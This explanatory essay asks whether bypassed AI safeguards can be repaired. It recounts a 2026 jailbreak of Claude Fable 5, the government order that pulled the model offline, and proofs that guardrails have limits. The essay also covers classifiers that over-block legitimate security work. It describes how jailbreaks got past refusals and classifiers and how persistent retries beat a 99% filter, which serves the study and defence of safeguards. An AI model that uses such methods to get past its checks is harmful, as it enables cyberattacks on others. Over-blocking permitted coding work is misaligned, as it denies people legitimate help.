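# Can a bypassed AI safeguard be repaired, or is restricting access the only response?

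## What is a bypassed safeguard, and why is it compared with a stolen password?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or code for a break-in. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers have been finding jailbreaks since chatbots became popular in late 2022, and developers usually respond with a patch, which is a change to the model or the systems around it that should stop the jailbreak from working. In June 2026, however, a reported jailbreak prompted a US government order that led the company Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Claude Fable 5, from every customer for almost three weeks.

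People disagree about whether patching is an adequate response. Some point out that a bank can cancel a stolen password, while an AI developer has no way to cancel a jailbreak. They conclude that developers can only restrict access, by limiting who can use a model, for what and how much, or by withdrawing it from everyone. Others reply that developers patch jailbreaks routinely and that each patch makes the next jailbreak harder to find. The two sides disagree partly about how safeguards work and partly about what counts as a repair.

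### Abilities and restraints

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Training sets these numbers using an enormous body of text, which includes material on chemistry and computer security. At this stage, very little restrains the model. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, these raw systems will, with some coaxing, describe how to make dangerous substances from household items. The developer therefore adds safety training before release, showing the model thousands of requests it should refuse and training it until it refuses both these and similar ones.

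Safety training changes a model's weights but mostly leaves its dangerous abilities in place. The report in The Indian Express describes a new method that strips the guardrails from freely modifiable models with very little effort, in effect reversing months of safety training. If that training had erased the dangerous knowledge, removing the refusals would not bring it back. A developer could try to keep dangerous material out of the training text, but that has to happen before the model exists, so it doesn't help once someone reports a jailbreak.

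Developers place classifiers around the model. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. In a 2024 explanation of jailbreaks, Microsoft gave the example of instructions for a firebomb. Most generative models at the time contained this knowledge, but filters and other techniques kept it from users. Anthropic combines classifiers with safety training, controls on who gets access, and monitoring of past conversations, on the theory that a prompt that gets past one layer may still fail at another.

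Wording alone can defeat these restraints because of how a language model takes its instructions. Kumari's Business Standard article *Explained* attributes the weakness to the gap between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse harmful ones. The German journalist Eva Wolfangel told the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk that the developer's rules and the user's request both reach the model as text, with no barrier between them, so the model has to weigh one against the other each time.

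### How much a jailbreak opens

Jailbreaks differ greatly, as the example of a bakery's chatbot shows. Suppose the chatbot has all the bakery's recipes and instructions to keep them private. The nervous owner adds a classifier that blocks anything to do with ingredients, even a customer's question about nuts. That question is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks.

If somebody finds a phrasing that gets the chatbot to reveal which flour goes into the rye bread, that is a minor jailbreak. It got past the classifier, but only to answer a harmless question that the owner had blocked as a precaution. If somebody else gets the full lemon tart recipe with a method that works for nothing else in the shop, that is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would be one reusable method that extracts most of the recipes. But if the lemon tart recipe is already in a widely sold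 cookbook, even a successful jailbreak gives the thief nothing new. The capability gain, or uplift, is what a jailbroken model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

These categories come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which applies them to cybersecurity. Anthropic calls the over-blocked zone the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra false positives would frustrate users. When the margin is wide, many jailbreaks unlock only harmless content.

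Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find universal ones eventually. It said it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make universal ones very expensive to produce.

### Why a password is easy to replace

Passwords leak constantly, and the remedy works so well that few people have reason to ask why it works.

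A password is an arbitrary string that opens an account only because a computer holds a matching record. Changing that record makes the old password useless. A jailbreak has no such record for the company to delete. It works because of how the model responds to language, which is a product of training that nobody at the company chose or can look up in a file.

The closest equivalent to changing a stored password is a technique from the security company Sophos. Vörös calls it "salting" in *Locking it down*, after the practice of adding a small variation to each stored password so that thieves cannot reuse work they did in advance. Extra training changes how a model internally represents refusal, so jailbreaks prepared against the standard version usually fail. Vörös tested this on two models, using 300 ready-made jailbreaks for each that all worked on the unaltered version. After salting,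 2.75% still worked on the first model and 1.35% on the second, and scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. On the first model, about half still worked after ordinary retraining or a change in the operator's instructions.

That is a large effect, but it was measured on two small, now old models and against one known type of attack. The figures also cover only the reuse of existing jailbreaks. A new password is as hard to guess as the old one was, but these figures don't measure how hard it is to find a new jailbreak for a salted model.

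A password is also separate from the thing it protects, so the bank can change it without touching the money. Safety training lacks this separation because the restraint and the ability share the same weights, and adjusting one can disturb the other. A classifier is much more like a password, since a developer can replace it and leave the model as it was. Anthropic did something like this after the launch of Fable 5, when it spent several weeks rewriting the rules its biology classifier uses to separate permitted content from blocked content. In this respect, the comparison with a password is more favorable to the developer than the people who use it tend to assume. But the replacement classifier still has to classify open-ended language, so it may share weaknesses with the old one, whereas a new random password shares nothing with the one it replaces.

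A bank doesn't have to recover a stolen password, because a reset makes the old one useless to the thief and everyone who bought it from him. Similarly, when a model runs on the developer's own computers, a patch that stops a jailbreak stops it for everyone who has learned it. This doesn't apply to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because its maker can neither update nor recall the copies. Jailbreaks also differ from passwords in that a variation on a patched jailbreak may still work, whereas a paraphrase of an old password won't open the account.

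A bank that suspects a leak can also reset every password without knowing which ones were stolen. A developer can strengthen a model in general, but it can't patch a specific method it has never seen. The New York Times reported that some people hoard new jailbreaks for this reason, so they can use them before companies fix them.

Finally, a password reset takes an honest customer about a minute, while a patch can hinder honest users for as long as it stays in place. To catch variations of the reported request, a safeguard has to block similar requests, including some that people make for ordinary reasons. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling security flaws who read the research behind the Fable 5 order, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the reported behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model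 for people defending their own software. Anthropic later blocked the reported technique, but acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, which is at least part of the harm Moussouris expected.

A developer may sometimes decide that the drawbacks of closing a loophole are too great. The security firm LayerX found a way to get Claude to attack a computer network and told Anthropic about it. Weeks later the loophole was still open, and The New York Times noted that closing it could also have kept companies from testing their own defences.

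Despite the problems above, jailbreaks are milder than stolen passwords in one respect, because a jailbreak may expose only part of what a safeguard protects. A stolen password usually gives access to everything in an account, so it resembles a universal jailbreak. It has no counterpart to the narrower jailbreak that let a customer learn about the rye flour. Finding a jailbreak therefore doesn't mean that the whole safeguard has failed.

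### Software bugs and copied fingerprints

Other security failures fall between stolen passwords and jailbreaks. A software bug that lets an attacker into a system can't be cancelled like a password, because nobody issued it, and attackers can't be made to forget it. Yet software companies fix bugs all the time. A bug is usually in a specific part of the code, so an engineer can find the faulty lines, change them, and often check that the fault has gone. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of security testing in the two fields, contrasts such small code changes with the many well-known AI weaknesses that have no known fix. Its example is images that fool image-recognition systems, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress.

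A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and companies disagree about how to handle reports of one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors treat outside researchers who report flaws, quotes OpenAI's view that problems with a model's security "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and so are a poor fit for reward programmes. Anthropic was more hopeful and widened its own programme to cover them. It still concedes, in a footnote to its account of the Fable 5 episode, that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

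Language models also offer more places to look for flaws than traditional software does. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, told Help Net Security (*Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, 2026) that unknown flaws in traditional software have been hard to find and exploit, often taking the resources of a state, while the ways of hiding a harmful intention in plain language are limitless. But software flaws are quickly becoming easier to find and exploit. By Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, does both better than all but the most skilled human experts. Software may therefore become more like language models in this respect, with flaws found more quickly.

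A jailbreak is more like a copied fingerprint than a bug. The owner can't get a new finger, so the remedy has to be at the scanner, which the manufacturer can improve until it tells living skin from a cast. The copy is then useless until someone makes a better one. A stricter scanner will also sometimes reject the rightful owner, for example when their hands are cold. Patching a safeguard works in much the same way, since a stricter classifier can block a known jailbreak but will also sometimes block legitimate requests. The comparison is limited because a person has only ten fingerprints to copy, while nobody can list all the prompts that might get past a safeguard.

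### The argument in steps

With these differences in view, the case for access restriction runs as follows:

1. The dangerous ability remains in the model, whatever safeguards the developer adds.
2. Nobody can recall a jailbreak once people know it.
3. A patch stops only the methods that the developer knows about.
4. People can always find new methods.
5. Therefore access restriction is the only response left.

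Premise 1 holds for the usual safeguards, which restrain what a model does with its abilities and leave the abilities in place.

Premise 2 is true, but it supports the argument much less than it seems to, because nobody can take back a stolen password either. The risk in both cases depends on whether the stolen password or known bypass still works, and that depends on how good the fix is.

So the argument depends mostly on the remaining two premises, and both are ambiguous. "The methods that the developer knows about" could mean the exact prompts in a report or everything that works for the same reason. A patch that stops only those prompts is nearly worthless, but one that generalises even moderately is worth having. How far real patches generalise is an empirical question.

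"People can always find new methods" could be a claim about whether such methods exist or about how hard they are to find. Theory gives some support to the first claim. NIST reports Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails holds against every adaptive attacker, and Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* covers a mathematical argument about filters with a similar conclusion. But Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts whose existence it establishes. The evidence on difficulty varies with the target. In 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful responses out of six models. Their prompts, which focused on misinformation, worked every time on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. By contrast, testers of Fable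 5 had worked for thousands of hours by its launch without finding a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. The two efforts had different goals, and a universal jailbreak is far harder to find than a single bad answer, so the figures don't measure a trend, but they do show how widely the difficulty can vary.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion requires a fifth, that a safeguard somebody can eventually bypass is no better than none. People don't judge safes this way, since manufacturers sell them by how long they resist a burglar. The conclusion also requires that restricting access avoids the problem, but a restricted model still has users, and thieves can steal their login credentials.

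### What "repair" can mean

The journalist Wolfangel observed that some tricks that used to work on chatbots hardly work any more, but also that every chatbot has been cracked. Both sides of the dispute could quote her, and both can be right because "repair" can mean at least three different things.

The most modest repair is to stop the reported method. The developer can easily check this by running the method again and counting how often it works. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in the Fable 5 report in over 99% of cases, which is clearly a repair in this sense. Even this kind of repair can take a surprisingly long time. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that one short phrase overrode operators' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, although anyone could use it for free.

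A more ambitious repair stops the whole family of methods that exploit the same weakness. Williams-King and colleagues think developers rarely manage this, and that most patches block one particular attack but leave similar routes open. They compare this with memory corruption, a programming error that lets an attacker's input overwrite parts of a computer's memory it should never reach. Memory-handling errors make up about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year, and decades of defensive work have not ended them in older programming languages. Programmers can prevent these errors by using a language that rules them out, or by proving the code correct, at great expense.

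So software offers a precedent for repairing a family of flaws, but the repair required building the software differently from the start. A comparable repair for language models would presumably have to go deeper than adding a new classifier. In Microsoft's 2024 account, for example, the company had updated its safety filters to deal with one well-known jailbreak, but the models behind the filters remained susceptible to it. Repairing a whole family is also harder to check, because the test has to use variations that the people who wrote the patch have not seen, and no one can say exactly which variations belong to the family.

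The most demanding sense of "repair" is to restore justified confidence in the safeguard. Resetting a stolen password does this, because the old password reveals nothing about a new, randomly chosen one. A jailbreak, however, shows that the developer's testing missed something, and it should change what everybody believes about how much else the testing missed. The size of that change depends on the jailbreak. A minor one that took experts weeks to find is almost reassuring, while a universal one that an amateur found easily ought to shake confidence in the whole safeguard, and blocking that one method would not restore that confidence.

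Ecologists use a rough calculation to count the fish in a lake, and the same calculation can estimate the number of possible jailbreaks. Suppose two teams search for jailbreaks independently. If they find *a* and *b* methods, with *m* in common, the total is about *a* × *b* / *m*. If each team finds ten methods and nine are the same, the estimate is about 11, so they have probably found nearly all of them. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, and the 19 different methods they found are a small part of the total. The formula assumes that all methods are equally easy to find, which is surely false. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

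## What happened when a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, US officials and Anthropic disagreed over how much one reported jailbreak revealed about the safeguards of a new model, Claude Fable 5. They reached opposite conclusions within a day, and Anthropic took the model offline. The sequence of events is well documented, but the two sides gave conflicting accounts of what Anthropic refused to do, and officials gave more than one reason for acting.

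### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic developed Fable 5 from Mythos, a model it had kept from the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released Mythos in April to 12 US technology and financial firms, including Amazon, and then to about 40 more software companies. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine several into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic wanted these firms to find and fix the flaws in their own systems before attackers found them, and called the programme Project Glasswing.

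On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which was released to everyone, has classifiers that send risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. According to CMOtech UK, the classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, some biology and chemistry, and large-scale attempts to copy the model's behaviour.

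This arrangement relied heavily on the safeguards. Anyone who bypassed all of them would have something close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic had repeatedly said publicly that models of that class were too dangerous for general release.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon researchers who tested Fable 5 in the days after its release found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings.

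According to Herrera and Nolan, the finding reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, 11 June, during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also stressed that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

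An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not explain. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented.

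US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for little more than three days.

Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the people the order covered. A company that already verified its customers' nationality could have complied and kept serving some of them.

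Senior Anthropic staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks deadlocked on Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time.

### Why officials wanted the model withdrawn

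David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's position on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" issued its order after Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks wanted the order lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass minor if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

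Anthropic had supplied much of this argument itself. According to Sacks, it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Amodei had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it got past the safety measures around science and biology, as The Decoder recalled in *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), said that if a company describes its product as a munition often enough, a government will eventually believe it. Anthropic had also justified releasing Fable 5 by the strength of its safeguards, so it could not easily dismiss a report that somebody had bypassed them.

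The officials also answered the objection that people can jailbreak every model. One of them told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak of Fable 5 is worse than the same jailbreak of a weaker model because it gives access to more dangerous capabilities.

Officials also could not be sure on 12 June how far the method went, and they had some reason to worry. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS cites a result that Anthropic had published in the documentation for Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks that the model carries out in many steps. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably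 judged that this one unlocked too little to count as universal.

The claim that Amodei refused to fix the problem is harder to assess. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to the company said it had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic did dispute that the jailbreak was serious, both that Friday and afterwards. But the patch that preceded the model's return came more than two weeks later. Unless Anthropic used some crude stopgap, it could comply within 90 minutes only by withdrawing the model.

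The sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had permission to release Fable 5. Officials complained that Anthropic had not followed a 2 June executive order on testing advanced models before release. The order was voluntary, and The Decoder noted that the clearinghouse that might have approved the release did not yet exist. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. A source close to the company had earlier said only that it notified the government several times and heard no objection.

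Officials had other reasons for the order besides the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to, according to a source close to the company.

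In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That reason had little to do with Anthropic's conduct. If it was the main one, withdrawing the model made sense whether or not Anthropic could fix the jailbreak, so the episode is weaker evidence than it first appears about whether a bypassed safeguard can be repaired.

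### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak had produced no capability gain. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic had already objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt practically all new releases in the industry if it became the general standard.

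Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. By her account for Luta Security, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted deliberately. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems. The jailbreak got it to produce corrected code instead, and the researchers then did further manual work to turn the corrections into scripts for testing them. Moussouris did not think this should be called a bypass. Defenders routinely find, fix and test flaws, and she considered help with that work the most valuable thing a model can do for them.

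Part of the disagreement may be about what to call the same code. A programmer can check a repair with a script that tries to trigger the flaw, and an attacker could use a similar script to exploit software that hasn't been repaired. Moussouris wrote of scripts that test patches, while Anthropic wrote of code that demonstrated an exploit. Under the rules for Fable 5's classifiers that Anthropic published after the model's return, fixing simple or known flaws is a benign use, but the classifiers should block the automatic generation of exploits. By those rules, it seems the demonstration should have been blocked, even if Haiku 4.5 could have written it too.

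The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing dangerous, but it is less useful for judging what their method could obtain. Weaker models could find all the flaws in the report, so testing on those flaws could not have revealed an ability that only Mythos 5 has. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no such ability, but the comparisons it described concern the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A more informative test would apply the jailbreak to software whose flaws other models miss.

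Moussouris was not a neutral reviewer, since she had spent years as a US expert negotiating exemptions from earlier export controls on security software. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. According to Axios, the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". That may explain why her review did not persuade officials, but it doesn't show that the review was wrong.

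More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They included Moussouris and, according to The Decoder, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor and Joe Levy of Sophos. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

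Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is evidence of what network defenders thought they were losing rather than a hundred independent reviews of the jailbreak. The letter is also in some tension with Anthropic's claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and that Fable 5 is safe because its safeguards hold this ability back.

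### The new classifier

Despite Moussouris's warning against attempting a fix, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that detects the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

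A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a request will probably block close copies of it too. Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to notice, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. Still, the 99% figure is more reassuring about casual users than about persistent ones, and it covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

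When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 takes over. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so a blocked user may still get much the same help. The patch therefore can't have removed much of the danger from the specific results in Amazon's report. It is more useful if the same technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, which the published comparisons don't rule out.

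The patch caused more false positives for programmers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and that she had predicted this disruption. She argued that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to use the weaker model whenever the classifier wrongly flags their requests. She also expected other US developers to make their own safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders. Neither she nor Anthropic quantified the extra false positives, so it is hard to tell how much work the patch disrupted.

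Anthropic has since allowed people to use a later model, Fable 5.1, to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Partly for that reason, its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Within months, the company had chosen to allow much of what the jailbreak had obtained. This favours Moussouris's view that finding flaws was never the dangerous part. The change may also reflect progress by rival models, since any one model adds less capability as the others improve.

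The government also tested the repair. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, the department's testers thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when the department acted against it. This suggests that testing before the order, instead of after it, might have led to a milder response. The order could still have been reasonable, because strong safeguards can have a serious gap.

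### Claims of other jailbreaks

Amazon's jailbreak is the only one in this episode that Anthropic confirmed and patched. Two other claims, which spread on the social network X, are much less certain.

The first reported jailbreak came shortly after the launch, before the shutdown. Someone known as Pliny the Liberator, who has a record of jailbreaking AI models, announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek for *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that the method had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security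 expert Bruce Schneier nonetheless presented the restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

Whether Pliny's method was a jailbreak depends on which safeguard is meant. Anthropic says the method got past the model's trained refusals, which are a safeguard. However, the company uses the word only for methods that defeat its core protections and give real help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is convenient for Anthropic, but it reflects the danger more closely. Neither article reports an independent test of the claim.

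The second claim appeared three days after Fable 5 came back. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) attributes the story to online rumours and a thread by the security researcher Vitto Rivabella, and its account is more cautious than its headline. Rivabella described a long series of attempts that only partly succeeded because the defences remained difficult to overcome reliably. The results reportedly included disinformation and other potentially harmful material. The account does not show that he reached the cyber abilities that had alarmed the government, or that Amazon's technique worked again. If the thread is accurate, Fable 5's safeguards could still be partly bypassed with considerable effort.

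### How the withdrawal ended

In mid-June the government seemed to want much more than a patch. Herrera and Nolan, citing press accounts, wrote that officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, although many security experts knew of no way to build them. There is less evidence for this demand than for the one Sacks made publicly, which was to fix Amazon's jailbreak. But one source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect resistance was impossible, a change of attitude might be enough, so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy".

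Anthropic never claimed its safeguards were unbreakable, and in its post announcing the end of the controls, it again predicted that people would find more jailbreaks. Lutnick withdrew the controls anyway, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

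Lutnick got commitments from Anthropic as well as the patch. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe a letter in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

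We can't say how much each of these factors mattered. The promises may have mattered as much as the classifier, and the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal may have given agencies some of the time they wanted to secure their own systems. But the government stopped restricting access after Anthropic had patched one jailbreak and promised to report others, even though Anthropic openly expected people to bypass the safeguard again.

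## Can any safeguard be made impossible to bypass?

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails (safeguards) holds against every prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5 three days later. If Vassilev is right, no developer could have built the impossible-to-bypass guardrails that officials reportedly wanted. Other researchers reached related conclusions in 2025 and 2026, but their assumptions vary widely, and some of the results have little bearing on real models.

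### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) considers an organisation with a policy on which prompts its AI system should refuse. He treats all the guardrails enforcing this policy as one "checker", a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. He assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, so that the result covers future designs as well as current ones. His main theorem also assumes an ideal system with no limit on computing power or prompt length.

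The reasoning goes back to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding those statements as new rules doesn't help, because the larger set has gaps of its own. Vassilev adapts a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer without making it acceptable.
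2. Pick a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that no program that short outputs them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this for even one prompt. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
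4. This search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever *n* is, and writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
5. So a program of far fewer than *n* bits outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of *n* bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these true statements.

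The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described in under twelve words" causes the same trouble, since it describes that number in eleven.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone. The statements that the checker can't verify are about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. The prompts in the proof even come from a set that the policy blocks by definition. So the proof shows that a finite checker can't verify some facts about forbidden prompts, but not that it fails to recognize them as forbidden.

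The conclusion also can't be true of every guardrail. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that a guard that blocks everything lets nothing forbidden through. To be correct, the conclusion has to be limited to guards that also let harmless material through.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The limit removes the logical obstacle. As Amer and colleagues show for a model's outputs, a length limit leaves only finitely many forbidden texts, so a perfect guard could in principle store the right verdict on every possible text. But nobody could build such a guard, because it would take too many resources. If a model takes prompts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible prompts, and Vassilev writes that the Earth lacks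 the resources to test them all.

### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

Older work gives firmer results. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this to almost any question about what a program does, and Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can recognise every computer virus. In 2023, David Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models whose answers contain programs.

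Amer and colleagues build on this work to say when a perfect guard is possible. They assume a model that could produce any text. A guard that makes no mistakes in either direction then exists exactly when the policy is "decidable", meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a text breaks it. A perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a guard with only finitely many could be turned into one by adding a table of corrections.

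This means a developer who patches mistakes one at a time will always have infinitely many left. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a simpler version of this argument, that a finite blacklist can't cover an infinite set of dangerous programs. The remaining mistakes could still be extremely rare, or so obscure that nobody ever comes across one.

A guard can perfectly enforce a ban on certain phrases, but not a ban on programs that will do something harmful, because no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. A time limit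 makes the question answerable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes spend nearly the whole limit on a single program. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases rarely arise by accident, which is much less reassuring about jailbreaks than about bugs, because people construct jailbreaks on purpose.

It is easier to watch a program run than to predict what it will do. In the model that Amer and colleagues use, a monitor that observes every action and can stop it in time enforces a ban on listed actions perfectly. If an AI agent can make payments only through such a monitor, no prompt will get a forbidden payment through. Some safeguards can therefore be impossible to bypass, provided that the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor observes all of them. This helps little when the text itself is harmful, as with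 instructions for a weapon, because once somebody has read them it is too late for the monitor to intervene.

Amer and colleagues' proof that no perfect guard against harmful instructions exists applies only if the recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They warn that it is "not a theorem about persuasion". No one has shown that "gives real help with a weapon" is undecidable in their sense, and the phrase is probably too vague for the theorem to apply until somebody turns it into a precise rule.

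### Harmful prompts that a filter cannot recognise

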